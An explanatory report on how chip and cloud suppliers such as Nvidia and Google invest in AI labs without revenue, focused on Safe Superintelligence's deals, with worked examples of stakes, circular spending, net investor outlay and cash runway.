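# Compute suppliers as investors in AI labs without revenue

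## AI labs without revenue and the companies that sell them compute

An AI lab is a company or institute that develops artificial intelligence models, the programs behind products such as chatbots and coding assistants. Most of the well-known labs earn money from those products. A revenue-free lab sells no product or service and pays its costs with investors' money. It still needs compute, meaning specialised chips and time on them, to train and run its models. Some companies that supply a lab with compute have also bought part of the lab, and these companies are called supplier-investors.

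AI labs without a commercial product have become common. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites a count by The Economist of 29 "neolabs", research companies founded by scientists who left established technology firms. All 29 started within two years, and together they raised $23 billion. Fewer than 35 per cent had released anything commercial, so at least 19 had nothing on the market. A few of these may earn money from research contracts or grants, so the number of labs with no revenue could be lower.

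### What training a model consumes

A large language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, software feeds the model text in small pieces, compares the model's prediction of the next piece with the actual next piece, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of pieces.

Training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per piece of text, by a common rule of thumb. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion pieces of text would therefore take 6 × 10²⁴ operations. One modern AI chip, at perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would need about 475 years to do this, while ten thousand working together would need about seventeen days. These are rough figures for a single run. Researchers also test their ideas in many smaller runs, which cost money even when they lead nowhere.

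A lab with customers needs chips to answer their requests as well as to develop its models. A lab without revenue avoids most of the cost of answering requests, but it also lacks the income that would have covered it.

The chips also need buildings, electricity, cooling and fast connections between machines. On Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), finance chief Anat Ashkenazi reported that Google's parent company had capital spending of $35.7 billion for the quarter, nearly all on technical infrastructure. About 60 per cent of the infrastructure money went on servers and 40 per cent on data centres and networking equipment. Search, YouTube and Google's cloud customers all use that equipment, so the total doesn't show how much it costs to train a model. It does give an idea of who can afford to build at this scale, since Alphabet spent more in those three months than the 29 neolabs had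 raised in total.

### Who designs the chips and who rents them out

Nvidia designs chips. Its main product is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which engineers first developed to draw images in video games. Training an AI model, like drawing an image, requires a huge number of simple calculations done at the same time, so GPUs suit both tasks. Most AI models now train on GPUs. According to Ars Technica's *Google unveils two new TPUs designed for the "agentic era"* (2026), most companies fully committed to building AI models take every Nvidia chip they can get.

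A cloud provider owns or leases data centres full of chips and rents out time on them, by the hour or under multi-year contracts. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the largest. Smaller specialists called neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius, rent out mostly Nvidia hardware. A lab that wants GPUs can rent them from many competing firms, or buy them if it has somewhere to put them.

Google designs its own AI chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU), and rents it out through its cloud business. According to Vahdat (2026), *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, the chip grew out of Google's internal needs more than a decade ago, including voice recognition and translation. In July, chief executive Sundar Pichai told investors that Google's cloud also rents out Nvidia's GPUs, and he listed one new lab, Ineffable Intelligence, among the customers for Google's AI infrastructure (Pichai 2026,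 *Q2 2026 earnings call*). Google also trains its own Gemini models, so it competes with some of the labs that rent its hardware.

For most of the TPU's history, outsiders could use one only by renting it from Google Cloud. Reports of negotiations were the first sign of a change. The Decoder relayed one unnamed person's account that Meta was considering spending billions of dollars on TPUs to run in its own facilities from 2027. In April 2026, Pichai told Alphabet's investors that Google would begin delivering TPUs to "a select group of customers in their own data centers".

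Google made its first TPU deliveries in the second quarter of 2026. Ghoshal (2026), in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*, reports that Ashkenazi confirmed them in July without naming the customers or describing the terms. She expected "the vast majority" of revenue from the existing sales agreements to come in 2027, according to Constellation Research's *Google Cloud starts shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker* (2026). By November, Vahdat, who runs Google's AI infrastructure, counted nearly 100 TPU customers, including both those who rent through the cloud and those with TPUs on their own premises. NDTV Profit's *Google Expands Gen-8 Lineup With TPU 8tx, 8i Max* reports that TPU sales contributed meaningfully to Google Cloud's $30.71 billion of revenue in the September quarter, but doesn't give an amount.

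Google can also offer TPUs through other cloud companies, though this route is limited so far. Futuriom's *Google and Blackstone to Create TPU Cloud Service* (2026) describes a new TPU cloud company in which the investment firm Blackstone will hold a majority stake. Blackstone is investing an initial $5 billion and plans to have 500 megawatts of capacity running in 2027. However, senior executives at the existing neoclouds Nebius, Lambda and CoreWeave told the technology news site The Information that they had no plans to adopt TPUs soon.

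A small number of TPUs are now housed outside Google's facilities, but Ghoshal reports that Google keeps most of them, either for its own work or to rent out. Supply is short, and according to Constellation Research, Pichai has said that his top priority in allocating chips is what Google needs for its own most advanced models. A lab that builds on TPUs still depends on Google for nearly all of its supply, while one that builds on GPUs depends on Nvidia's designs but can rent the same chip from different cloud providers.

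### Equity, funding rounds and two kinds of investor

A company without sales pays for its chips mainly by selling equity, which is ownership in the form of shares. In a funding round, the company issues new shares and investors buy them at a negotiated price per share. The company's valuation is that price multiplied by the total number of shares.

Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati founded, gives a simple case. Singh reports that it raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion. If the $12 billion includes the new money, the investors received 2/12 of the company, or 16.7 per cent. If the $12 billion is the value before the new money came in, they received 2/14, or 14.3 per cent. Press reports often leave out which of the two they mean. (Thinking Machines has since launched Tinker, a platform for customising AI models, so it no longer counts as a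 lab with nothing to offer.)

A lab can buy chips with the money it has raised, but not with its valuation. According to Singh's figures, SSI, the lab at the centre of this subject, had raised about $3 billion in total when it reached a reported valuation of $32 billion.

Equity appeals to labs whose results may be many years away because they do not have to repay it on a fixed date, as they would a loan. In exchange, the founders give up part of any future profit and usually some control of the company.

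A venture fund raises money from institutions and wealthy individuals, buys stakes in young companies and profits by selling those stakes for more than it paid. A strategic investor is a company with a business of its own that also stands to gain from the stake in other ways. It may want to win the young company as a customer, see its technology early or keep it away from a competitor. A chip company that invests in a lab can hope that its stake will rise in value and that the lab will order its chips, and the orders may arrive long before the lab has anything to sell. A strategic investor may well be more patient than a venture fund, but its interests can conflict with those of the other shareholders, for example over how much the lab should spend on hardware.

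### Safe Superintelligence Inc.

Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) in June 2024. Sutskever had been OpenAI's chief scientist until the month before, Gross had led AI work at Apple, and Levy had been a researcher at OpenAI. Gross left for Meta in July 2025, and Sutskever took over as chief executive. SSI had about 50 employees at the time, in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv.

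Superintelligence usually means an AI system that surpasses human abilities across a wide range of tasks. The founding statement of Safe Superintelligence commits the company to "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". The founders promised "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles", and wrote that their business model leaves safety, security and progress "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". ABC News' *OpenAI founder Sutskever sets up new AI company devoted to "safe superintelligence"* quoted the same words when it reported the launch.

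The promise concerns only short-term pressure. It does not rule out a product, since superintelligence is itself to be the product. SSI is not a charity, and its shareholders presumably hope for a return. The founders also counted those shareholders among the company's protections: "Our team, investors, and business model are all aligned to achieve SSI." They did not explain what would keep the investors aligned with that goal, or say whether investors' profits were capped. Hetzner (2024) pointed out at the time that the statement did not make clear how the company would pay its bills and earn its investors a return.

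Two years later, in July 2026, SSI still had no product (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). In August, Globes reported that Gavin Baker, an SSI investor, had predicted the company would launch its first language model within days (*SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*). Much else in that article is rumour, and Singh's description of the company in October mentions no such launch. Releasing a model would not necessarily bring SSI revenue, because it could release the model for free.

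Until SSI charges for something, it needs outside money for every chip it uses. A lab with customers can put part of its income towards more hardware and show its sales to a bank when it wants a loan, but a lab without revenue has only its cash and whatever it can raise next. The lab's runway is how long its cash will last at the present rate of spending. SSI does not publish its spending, but a hypothetical lab with $3 billion in cash that spends $300 million a year on compute could continue for ten years, leaving salaries aside. If it used ten times as much compute at the same prices, the cash would last one year. SSI has announced an increase of that size, which according to Dina it expects to achieve within twelve months with Nvidia's investment.

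That investment, a reported $5 billion, is more than half of the money SSI is known to have raised. Alphabet, whose cloud business provides SSI with TPUs, is reportedly a shareholder too. The founders made their promise of insulation before either company's stake was public. The investors they named in SSI's first large round, in September 2024, included several venture firms.

### The question in two parts

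Suppliers that invest in labs without revenue may gain influence over them through votes and contract rights. They may also gain influence informally, if a lab's managers take account of a supplier's wishes because they could not easily replace its chips or money.

The second part is whether that influence affects a lab the way customers would. Paying users complain, leave or ask for something new, and a lab that depends on their fees has to respond. A supplier-investor could strongly influence a lab without putting this kind of pressure on it. It might care a great deal about how many chips the lab orders, and very little about what the lab does with them or how soon anyone can use the result. Or it might press for a product, as customers do, because a lab with sales can afford more chips.

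Most of the contracts that would settle the matter are secret. Some facts come from company announcements, filings and journalists' unnamed sources, and much of the rest is inferred from which companies depend on which others. The evidence on SSI is thin. Globes reported an unsourced estimate that some of SSI's backers were pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. It listed Nvidia and Alphabet among SSI's backers, along with the venture firm Sequoia and other financial investors, so even if the report is right, the pressure may have come from shareholders who sell SSI nothing.

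## Safe Superintelligence's deals with Google and Nvidia, and similar labs

The public record of SSI's dealings with its chip suppliers consists of two company announcements, neither of which included a price, and some press reports that rely mostly on unnamed sources. In April 2025 Google announced that SSI was using its TPUs. In July 2026 SSI and Nvidia announced that Nvidia had invested in the lab and that SSI would get access to Nvidia's newest hardware.

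### Google's chips and two reported stakes

On 9 April 2025, during its cloud conference in Las Vegas, Google named SSI among 21 startups that were beginning or expanding their work with Google Cloud. Mowry (2025), who runs Google's partnerships with startups, wrote one sentence about the lab in *Global startups are building the future of AI on Google Cloud*, saying that it was using TPUs to speed up its research and development. The only other listed company he described as a TPU user was Udio, which generates music. He did not say when SSI had started using TPUs, how many it had or what it was paying.

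Press reports that week suggested that SSI got most of its compute from Google. Data Center Dynamics (2025) relayed a TechCrunch story in which one unnamed source said Google Cloud was SSI's primary computing provider. That alone would not show a preference for TPUs, because Google Cloud also rents out Nvidia's GPUs. But Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* cites two people who said SSI was mainly using TPUs for its research. TechCrunch and Reuters may have spoken to some of the same people, so their accounts are not necessarily independent.

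This made SSI an unusual customer, since Nvidia's GPUs had more than 80 per cent of the AI chip market at the time, according to Reuters. Mowry told Reuters that the companies building large general-purpose models were moving towards Google. A lab led by Sutskever was a useful example for him, however much it was spending.

The same Reuters story was the first to report, citing one unnamed source, that Alphabet and Nvidia had both invested in SSI. Spokespeople for all three companies declined to comment. Reuters also cited unnamed sources as saying that SSI had recently been valued at $32 billion in a funding round led by the investment firm Greenoaks. It could not determine the terms of Alphabet's and Nvidia's investments, including the price each paid and the size of its stake.

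Other outlets have since treated Alphabet's stake as fact. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) listed both Alphabet and GV, Alphabet's venture capital arm, among SSI's backers. Globes named Alphabet as an investor a month later. Neither outlet gave a source, and both may have been repeating the 2025 report, so they add little to it. If Alphabet does own shares, it would gain from the success of a lab that might one day compete with its Gemini models.

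### Nvidia's investment in July 2026

Safe Superintelligence and Nvidia (2026) announced what they called a long-term partnership on 27 July. They confirmed that Nvidia had made a "substantial" investment but did not disclose the amount. Bloomberg first reported a figure, and a Reuters story carried by CNA cited a person briefed on the deal who put the investment at $5 billion in equity. According to The Insider, a Russian-language news site, a source familiar with the investment told The Information that it was worth several billion dollars.

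The $5 billion was a very large sum for SSI but a modest one for Nvidia. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) gives Nvidia's revenue for the quarter that ended on 25 October as $115.8 billion, which is about $5 billion every four days.

The size of Nvidia's shareholding is unknown because the price per share is unknown. Press reports in July still gave SSI's valuation as $32 billion, but that figure dates from April 2025. If SSI was valued at $32 billion before the new money, Nvidia's $5 billion would have bought 5/37 of the company, or about 13.5 per cent. At a valuation of $100 billion, it would have bought 5/105, or less than 5 per cent. Any shares Nvidia still holds from the investment that Reuters reported in 2025 would add to its stake.

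SSI attributed the timing to the state of its research, saying in a post on X that Dina quotes that it had "reached the point where our research is worth scaling". Sutskever made the same point in the joint release. He has revealed very little about the research, except that it focuses on overlooked aspects of how the human brain works.

Two people briefed on the matter told Reuters that the deal had come together within weeks. The public record doesn't show whether Nvidia could judge SSI's research quickly or already knew something about it, perhaps as a shareholder.

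### Reading the joint release

The release is the only document in which SSI and a supplier jointly describe their relationship. It is short, and almost every sentence in its main text leaves out a detail that would affect how much influence Nvidia has.

The companies wrote in their release that Nvidia's investment, combined with access to its Vera Rubin platform, would let SSI increase its compute "by an order of magnitude", or roughly tenfold. They gave no starting point or deadline, though SSI set a deadline of twelve months in a separate post on X. They also did not define compute, which could mean the number of chips or the number of calculations the chips can perform. The difference matters because newer chips are faster. For example, if a lab has 10,000 chips and each new chip does the work of three old ones, it can reach ten times its calculating power by adding 30,000 new chips,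 while reaching ten times its number of chips would take another 90,000.

Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, presented the Vera Rubin system in January 2026. It combines six chips, including AI processors and networking chips, in a single rack. According to Dina, it had reached full production only that July. Access to it may therefore have been quite valuable to SSI in itself, since a lab with plenty of cash can still have to wait for chips.

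The companies did not explain what "access" means. SSI might buy the machines and put them in a data centre, rent them from a cloud company, or get priority in buying or renting them. Sutskever spoke only of "having access to a big NVIDIA computer". If SSI does spend the investment on Nvidia's hardware, much of the money will go back to Nvidia, directly or through a cloud company. Globes thought this likely. Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026) mentioned the SSI investment when discussing Nvidia's practice of financing its own customers.

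SSI also agreed to help Nvidia with its "current and future compute platforms", using what the two companies call SSI's unique insights into the future of AI. A chip company has to decide years in advance which kinds of calculation its products should do well, so it benefits from knowing what leading researchers expect to need. SSI could benefit too if future chips suit its methods better.

Nvidia also sells those platforms to SSI's competitors. Dina notes that OpenAI is deploying the same generation of hardware. If Nvidia sped up an operation on SSI's advice, every other buyer would get the improvement, and a careful competitor might guess the reason for it. The release doesn't mention any limit on how Nvidia may use what it learns from SSI.

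Nvidia entered the partnership with SSI after "obtaining rare access into the company's closely guarded research", according to the release. This is the clearest evidence that a supplier has received confidential information from SSI. An investor would understandably want to see the research before paying billions of dollars for shares in a company with nothing else to inspect. But the companies did not disclose who at Nvidia saw the research, what they saw, what they agreed to keep confidential or whether they could see more later. Neither SSI nor Google has described any similar access for Alphabet.

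Axios called the deal a public validation of sorts for SSI. It is reasonable to give Nvidia's opinion some weight, since Nvidia invested heavily after seeing research that almost nobody else outside the lab had seen. But Nvidia also sells the chips SSI needs to scale up, so it might have found the deal attractive even if it thought SSI had only a small chance of success. SiliconANGLE wrote that Nvidia had credited SSI with several significant research milestones, but the joint release mentions none.

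The release ends with a short description of SSI, which lists Andreessen Horowitz, DST Global, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital as investors. The list is not meant to be complete, since the sentence begins "SSI's investors include" and leaves out Nvidia, whose investment is the subject of the release. Alphabet's absence therefore does not show that it had sold its shares or had never owned any.

The release also states that Nvidia has "additionally" invested in SSI. The previous sentence announces the partnership, so the word probably means "besides the partnership" and not "for a second time". The wording therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the report that Nvidia already owned shares in 2025.

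The announcement carries a legal notice, standard for American listed companies, that classes expectations about the partnership as forward-looking statements, which are not guarantees. SSI and Nvidia expect the tenfold increase but do not guarantee it. Any firm promise about how many chips Nvidia will deliver, or when, would be in contracts that neither company has published.

### Whether SSI is leaving Google's chips

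SSI relied mainly on TPUs before the Nvidia deal, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*. This agrees with what two sources told Reuters in 2025. The Decoder's full headline describes the deal as a shift away from Google's chips, and Sutskever called it "our big bet on the Vera Rubin platform".

Neither SSI nor Nvidia has announced that SSI will stop using TPUs. The release doesn't mention Google. SSI might keep its TPUs and add Nvidia's machines, or move everything to Nvidia's hardware and let its contract with Google end.

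Nvidia could supply most of SSI's compute within a year, even if SSI keeps every TPU it has. If SSI runs entirely on TPUs today and increases its compute tenfold by adding only Vera Rubin machines, 90% of its compute would then be on Nvidia hardware. The release implies, but does not state, that the whole increase will come from Vera Rubin.

SSI could also change chips without leaving Google's data centres. Observer reports that Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle Cloud all have Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks running. If SSI rents these from Google Cloud, Google would still earn money from SSI, while SSI's software would run on Nvidia's chips. The WSJ's account covers the type of chip but doesn't establish where SSI's new machines will be. How easily SSI can switch chips also affects what it can demand from each supplier.

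### How much SSI has raised

Published totals for SSI's funding range from about $2 billion to $8 billion, mostly because only some of them include Nvidia's investment.

| Account | Before Nvidia's July 2026 investment | Including it |
|---|---|---|
| The Decoder | about $2 billion | not given |
| The Information, relayed by The Insider | over $3 billion | not given |
| Globes | about $2 billion, by subtraction | $7 billion |
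| PitchBook, cited by SiliconANGLE | not given | more than $7 billion, if it includes Nvidia |
| The Economist, relayed by Singh | $3 billion, by subtraction | $8 billion |

Accounts that put SSI's earlier funding at about $2 billion give a total of $7 billion with Nvidia's investment, and those that put it at $3 billion give a total of $8 billion. SiliconANGLE published PitchBook's figure on the day of the Nvidia announcement and did not say whether it included the new investment. If the figure excluded it, SSI's total would be above $12 billion, which no other account supports.

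Accounts of SSI's earlier rounds therefore differ by about $1 billion, possibly because some leave out a round or an investor. Singh reports that SSI raised its first $1 billion within four months of its launch. Data Center Dynamics still gave that as the total in April 2025, when Reuters was already reporting a newer round.

These totals measure money raised since 2024. SSI has already spent some of it, and Nvidia may be paying its share in instalments, so SSI could have much less in the bank.

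### After the announcement

In late August, Globes published the most detailed account of what SSI might be building. It reported that SSI had apparently found a way for a model to keep changing its weights as it reads. Today's language models stop changing their weights after training, and they hold anything new they read in a temporary store that disappears when the conversation ends. The article relied on unnamed experts and a social media post by an unnamed researcher, which is thin evidence, and SSI has not confirmed any of it.

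If the account is right, however, the success of a lab that Nvidia partly owns could reduce Nvidia's chip sales. Globes suggested that such a method would make language models more efficient and could reduce the number of processors that large AI companies have to buy. But the method could also increase sales. Lior Prosor, a venture investor whom Observer interviewed about Nvidia, argued that when AI output becomes cheaper, buyers purchase more and new buyers appear. The question would matter less to an investor that sells no chips.

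Huang spoke for Nvidia in the July release, in which Sutskever said SSI was proud to work with "Jensen and the NVIDIA team". Huang resigned in the autumn, no later than 17 November. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, became interim chief executive, and the board's chair ruled out bringing Huang back.

His departure does not cancel any contract Nvidia signed with SSI, but it might affect any unwritten agreements between the two men, such as how patient Nvidia would be or how quickly SSI would get its machines. There is no public sign that the relationship has changed. Observer also reports that Nvidia earned nearly $20 billion from its first production shipments of Rubin in the quarter to October, but neither Nvidia nor SSI has disclosed whether any of those machines went to SSI.

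### What remains secret

SSI is a private company and does not have to publish its agreements with shareholders. Nvidia and Alphabet have to report to their own investors, but a stake in one small lab can disappear inside their much larger totals. The following points are not public:

- whether Nvidia or Alphabet has a seat on SSI's board, or may send someone to listen to its meetings;
- whether their shares carry votes, and whether either company can block decisions such as a sale of SSI;
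- whether SSI has to buy or rent a minimum amount of Nvidia's hardware, and how much of the $5 billion it may spend on other things;
- whether SSI has promised to use only Nvidia's chips for some of its work, or to refuse money from Nvidia's competitors;
- whether SSI still uses TPUs, and whether it has a cloud commitment to Google that it must pay for even if it stops;
- whether Nvidia paid the whole $5 billion at once or will pay in stages, for instance as SSI installs new machines.

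A board seat would give Nvidia a formal say in SSI's decisions and regular information about the company. A minimum purchase requirement would give Nvidia neither, but it would commit SSI to future spending, and SSI has no income to pay for it. Staged payments could give Nvidia the most influence if it were free to withhold the next one, because SSI would have to keep Nvidia satisfied to continue expanding.

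SSI may not have agreed to all of this. Sutskever's reputation gave him some bargaining power, and Globes reported earlier that SSI had turned down an offer from Meta to buy the company. Investors who want to own part of a famous lab sometimes accept weak rights. But Nvidia and Alphabet may have special rights that the companies have not disclosed.

### Other young labs and their suppliers

Outsiders know little about most labs of this kind. Only slightly more than half of the 29 neolabs The Economist counted had published any code, according to Singh, and much of that was for research demonstrations. Their compute contracts usually become public when a cloud company wants to advertise a new customer.

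Ineffable Intelligence is the lab most similar to SSI. David Silver founded it in London after leading DeepMind's research on AlphaGo, the program that beat the world champion at the board game Go. It has raised $1.1 billion in its seed round, a company's first large sale of shares. Google Cloud (2026) announced in June that Ineffable had chosen it as its preferred cloud partner. At the time, The Next Web's *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* described the company as having no product.

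Ineffable is building systems that learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries something, receives a score and adjusts itself to score better next time. The program has to run constantly to produce the experience it learns from. A lab that works this way needs a lot of compute to run its models as well as to adjust them, even without customers. Staying out of the market therefore saves it less compute than it would save a lab that trains mainly on existing text.

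Google will supply Ineffable with Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs, in a cluster that Google describes as one of the largest of that type on its cloud. Both chip companies therefore benefit from Ineffable's spending, Google because it rents out the GPUs and Nvidia because it makes them. "Preferred" does not mean exclusive, and Google did not disclose the contract's length or value.

Mirendil is a newer lab that works on speeding up AI development. Mowry (2026) announced in August, in *Mirendil taps AI Hypercomputer TPUs and GPUs for pre- and post-training applications*, that the lab uses both TPUs and GPUs. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge quantity of data, and post-training later shapes how it behaves. A lab that can use both types of chip should find it easier to switch between them, although Mirendil would still be renting both from Google.

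Thinking Machines Lab, by contrast, already offers a product, Tinker. In April 2026 it expanded its partnership with Google Cloud. According to eWeek's *Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab Lands Billion-Dollar Google Cloud Deal* (2026), people familiar with the agreement told TechCrunch that it was worth single-digit billions of dollars.

| Lab | Compute deal | Is the supplier a shareholder? | Product | Revenue |
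|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | TPUs from Google Cloud (2025); access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin (2026) | Nvidia: yes, reportedly for $5 billion. Alphabet: yes, according to one unnamed source | None as of July 2026 | None as of July 2026 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Vera Rubin GPUs through Google Cloud (2026) | Google's announcement names no investors | None as of June 2026 | Presumably none |
| Mirendil | TPUs and GPUs from Google Cloud (2026) | Unclear for Google | Unclear | Unclear |
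| Thinking Machines Lab | Google Cloud, reportedly for single-digit billions of dollars (2026) | Unclear for Google | Tinker | Amount unclear |

These four labs are not a representative sample, because all of them have used Google Cloud and Google announced at least three of the deals. A cloud contract doesn't make Google a shareholder. Ineffable may depend on Google for nearly all its compute while Google owns no part of the company. Google would then have influence as a supplier, but no votes or shareholder's rights to information.

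At the bottom of the reported range, $1 billion, Thinking Machines' compute contract with Google would use half of the $2 billion that the lab raised, and a $3 billion contract would exceed the whole sum. The payments may be spread over several years, and Thinking Machines can put whatever Tinker earns towards them, an option that SSI does not have.

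## How a supplier's investment comes back as purchases

A lab that sells shares to its compute supplier often spends much of the money on that supplier's chips. The supplier then gets that money back as sales revenue. This is circular spending, which bankers and journalists more often call circular financing.

When the investor is a cloud provider, the money passes between only two companies. The provider buys new shares from the lab for cash. This doesn't reduce the provider's reported profit, because the shares are an asset. The lab then signs a contract for compute, which may include a promise to spend a set sum on the provider's services, called a cloud commitment. The provider counts the contract as backlog, meaning sales it has agreed but not yet delivered. The lab pays as it uses the chips, and the provider records those payments as revenue.

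Nvidia's money usually passes through a third company, because labs mostly rent its chips from cloud companies. The cloud company buys the chips, often with borrowed money, and Nvidia books the sale when it delivers them. The lab then pays rent for years, and that rent has to cover the cloud company's electricity, buildings and staff as well as the chips. Nvidia therefore gets paid sooner than a cloud provider would, but receives a smaller share of what the lab spends. If the lab runs out of cash, the cloud company bears the losses on the idle chips unless Nvidia has promised to cover them.

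Google owns part of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and also supplies it with TPUs. In *TPUv7*, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) broke down Anthropic's order for a million of them. Anthropic would buy 400,000 in finished racks for about $10 billion from Broadcom, through which Google gets its TPUs, and rent the other 600,000 from Google Cloud for an estimated $42 billion. That comes to $25,000 for each chip it buys and $70,000 for each chip it rents. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the rent includes power, buildings and upkeep, but they show how much more a cloud provider can take in per chip than a company that only sells hardware. By the same estimate, the rental contract accounted for most of the $49 billion that Google Cloud added to its backlog that quarter.

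### What the investment costs the supplier

A supplier that earns a profit on the lab's purchases recovers part of its investment. If it would not have made those sales otherwise, the investment costs it:

**net outlay = I × (1 − s × m)**

I is the investment, s is the share of it that the lab spends on the investor's products, and m is the investor's gross margin, the part of the price left after the direct cost of providing the product.

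Suppose a chip company with a 70 per cent gross margin invests $5 billion in a lab, and the lab spends 80 per cent of it on the company's chips. Those $4 billion of chips cost $1.2 billion to make, so the company earns $2.8 billion on the sale and its net outlay is $2.2 billion. The 80 per cent is invented, but the margin is realistic for Nvidia. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) gives Nvidia's gross margin as 74.8 per cent in the quarter to October, which would reduce the outlay to about $2 billion.

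A cloud provider probably earns a lower margin. Patel and colleagues estimated that a seventh-generation TPU costs Google about 44 per cent less to own and run than a comparable Nvidia system, and that outside customers might pay up to 30 per cent less. If the Nvidia system costs $100, Google spends $56 and charges at least $70, so it keeps at least a fifth of the rent. The table uses one fifth as the cloud provider's margin. It also assumes that when a lab rents from a third company, half of the rent goes to the chip company.

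| How the lab gets its chips | s | m | Net outlay on $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys them from the investor, a chip company | 0.8 | 0.7 | $2.2 billion |
| Rents them from a third company, which bought them from the investor | 0.4 | 0.7 | $3.6 billion |
| Rents them from the investor, a cloud provider | 0.8 | 0.2 | $4.2 billion |

In the last case, the provider invests $5 billion and gets $4 billion back as revenue, but it is still $4.2 billion out of pocket because it spends most of that revenue on providing the compute.

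The formula leaves out taxes, research costs and the years a lab may take to spend the money. It also leaves out the value of the investor's shares, which may turn out to be far more than $5 billion, or nothing. If the lab fails after buying its chips, the chip company in the first row loses $2.2 billion overall.

### Chips that would have sold anyway

In a shortage, the lab's purchases may not be extra sales. If the chip company could have sold the same chips to another buyer at the same price, it would have earned its $2.8 billion without investing anything. The investment then costs the full $5 billion, however much of it the lab spends on the investor's chips. It may be that only some of the purchases are extra. If a quarter were, the investment would cost $4.3 billion.

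This is a serious objection because Nvidia's chips were still scarce in 2026. An investor that would have sold its chips anyway must want something else from the lab. It may expect the shares to rise. It may also want information, such as the advice on future hardware that SSI has agreed to give Nvidia.

A supplier may also invest to influence which chips a lab builds on. Patel and colleagues argue that Nvidia buys shares in leading labs to protect its position as their chip supplier. A lab that threatens to move to TPUs can demand better terms. Nvidia could cut its prices, but that would lower its gross margin and alarm its shareholders. If it buys shares instead, the lab gets money and chip prices stay the same. In November 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had saved about 30 per cent on its Nvidia hardware before installing any TPUs. Nvidia later replaced its planned investment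 in OpenAI with a smaller one, so the true saving may be lower. The argument would also fit SSI, which was mainly using TPUs when Nvidia announced its investment, though neither company has explained the deal this way.

Nvidia also has to find buyers for chips it has not yet made. By late October 2026, it had promised to spend $390 billion on supplies and manufacturing capacity, up from $119 billion six months earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. Even if Nvidia can easily sell this year's chips, it might still value a lab that is likely to buy more in 2028.

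### Cloud commitments in the FTC's findings

The best evidence that investments and purchases go together comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a competition regulator, whose staff examined three partnerships between cloud providers and AI labs. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) lists the sums that the companies had announced or the press had reported:

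| Partnership | Investment | Lab's cloud commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, leaving out any commitment tied to Amazon's latest $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

FTC staff found that the partnerships required the labs to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud services. Anthropic committed to spend more with Google than Google invested, which was possible because Anthropic also had money from customers and other investors. A lab without revenue would have to meet such a commitment entirely from investors' money.

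FTC staff saw signs in internal documents that several of the companies may have viewed the investments and the cloud contracts as linked, although at least one cloud provider had claimed publicly that its own were separate and negotiated by different teams. One provider listed its strategic reasons for a partnership and put the chance of a large cloud commitment first.

FTC staff thought circular spending might have been one way for the providers to limit their possible losses. One provider was not very worried about losses because, according to its documents, it could resell the capacity it had built for the lab or use it internally if the lab could not raise or earn enough money.

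This reasoning supports the objection about scarce chips, since a provider that can easily find another customer does not need the lab to fill its data centres. But it holds only while demand stays high. A lab may well run out of money because investors have lost interest in AI. Other labs would then be cutting their spending too, and the provider would struggle to resell the capacity at a good price.

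### How a larger compute bill shortens the runway

A supplier's investment can leave a lab with more money in the bank and less time before it needs to raise more. The lab's runway is:

**runway = cash ÷ (monthly spending − monthly revenue)**

A hypothetical lab has $3 billion in cash and no revenue. It spends $80 million a month on compute and $20 million on everything else, so its cash will last 30 months. A supplier then invests $5 billion, and the lab starts using ten times as much compute at the same unit price. Its spending rises to $820 million a month, and its $8 billion will last less than ten months. Without the extra compute, the same money would have lasted 80 months.

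Newer chips reduce this effect because they usually do more calculations for the same money. If they halved the cost of each unit of compute, the lab would pay $400 million a month for its tenfold increase, and its cash would last 19 months, still 11 months less than before the supplier invested.

*Top 10 Risks of the AI Boom to Financial Stability* (Richter, 2026) quotes a November speech in which Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned that specialised AI chips may lose their value quickly as newer technology overtakes them. A lab that buys its chips outright, or commits to renting the same ones for years, could therefore pay more for its compute than a competitor that waited.

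Revenue would make a lab's money last longer. If the lab in the example earned $500 million a month from customers, its $8 billion would last 25 months even with the full $820 million of monthly spending. Barr said that cloud and chip companies had invested over $100 billion in AI labs and young cloud companies, which he called critical for the firms receiving it. He argued that for the industry's investments to pay off, those firms will eventually have to replace their suppliers' money with revenue from paying customers; SSI has not begun to do so.

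### Nvidia's $100 billion plan for OpenAI

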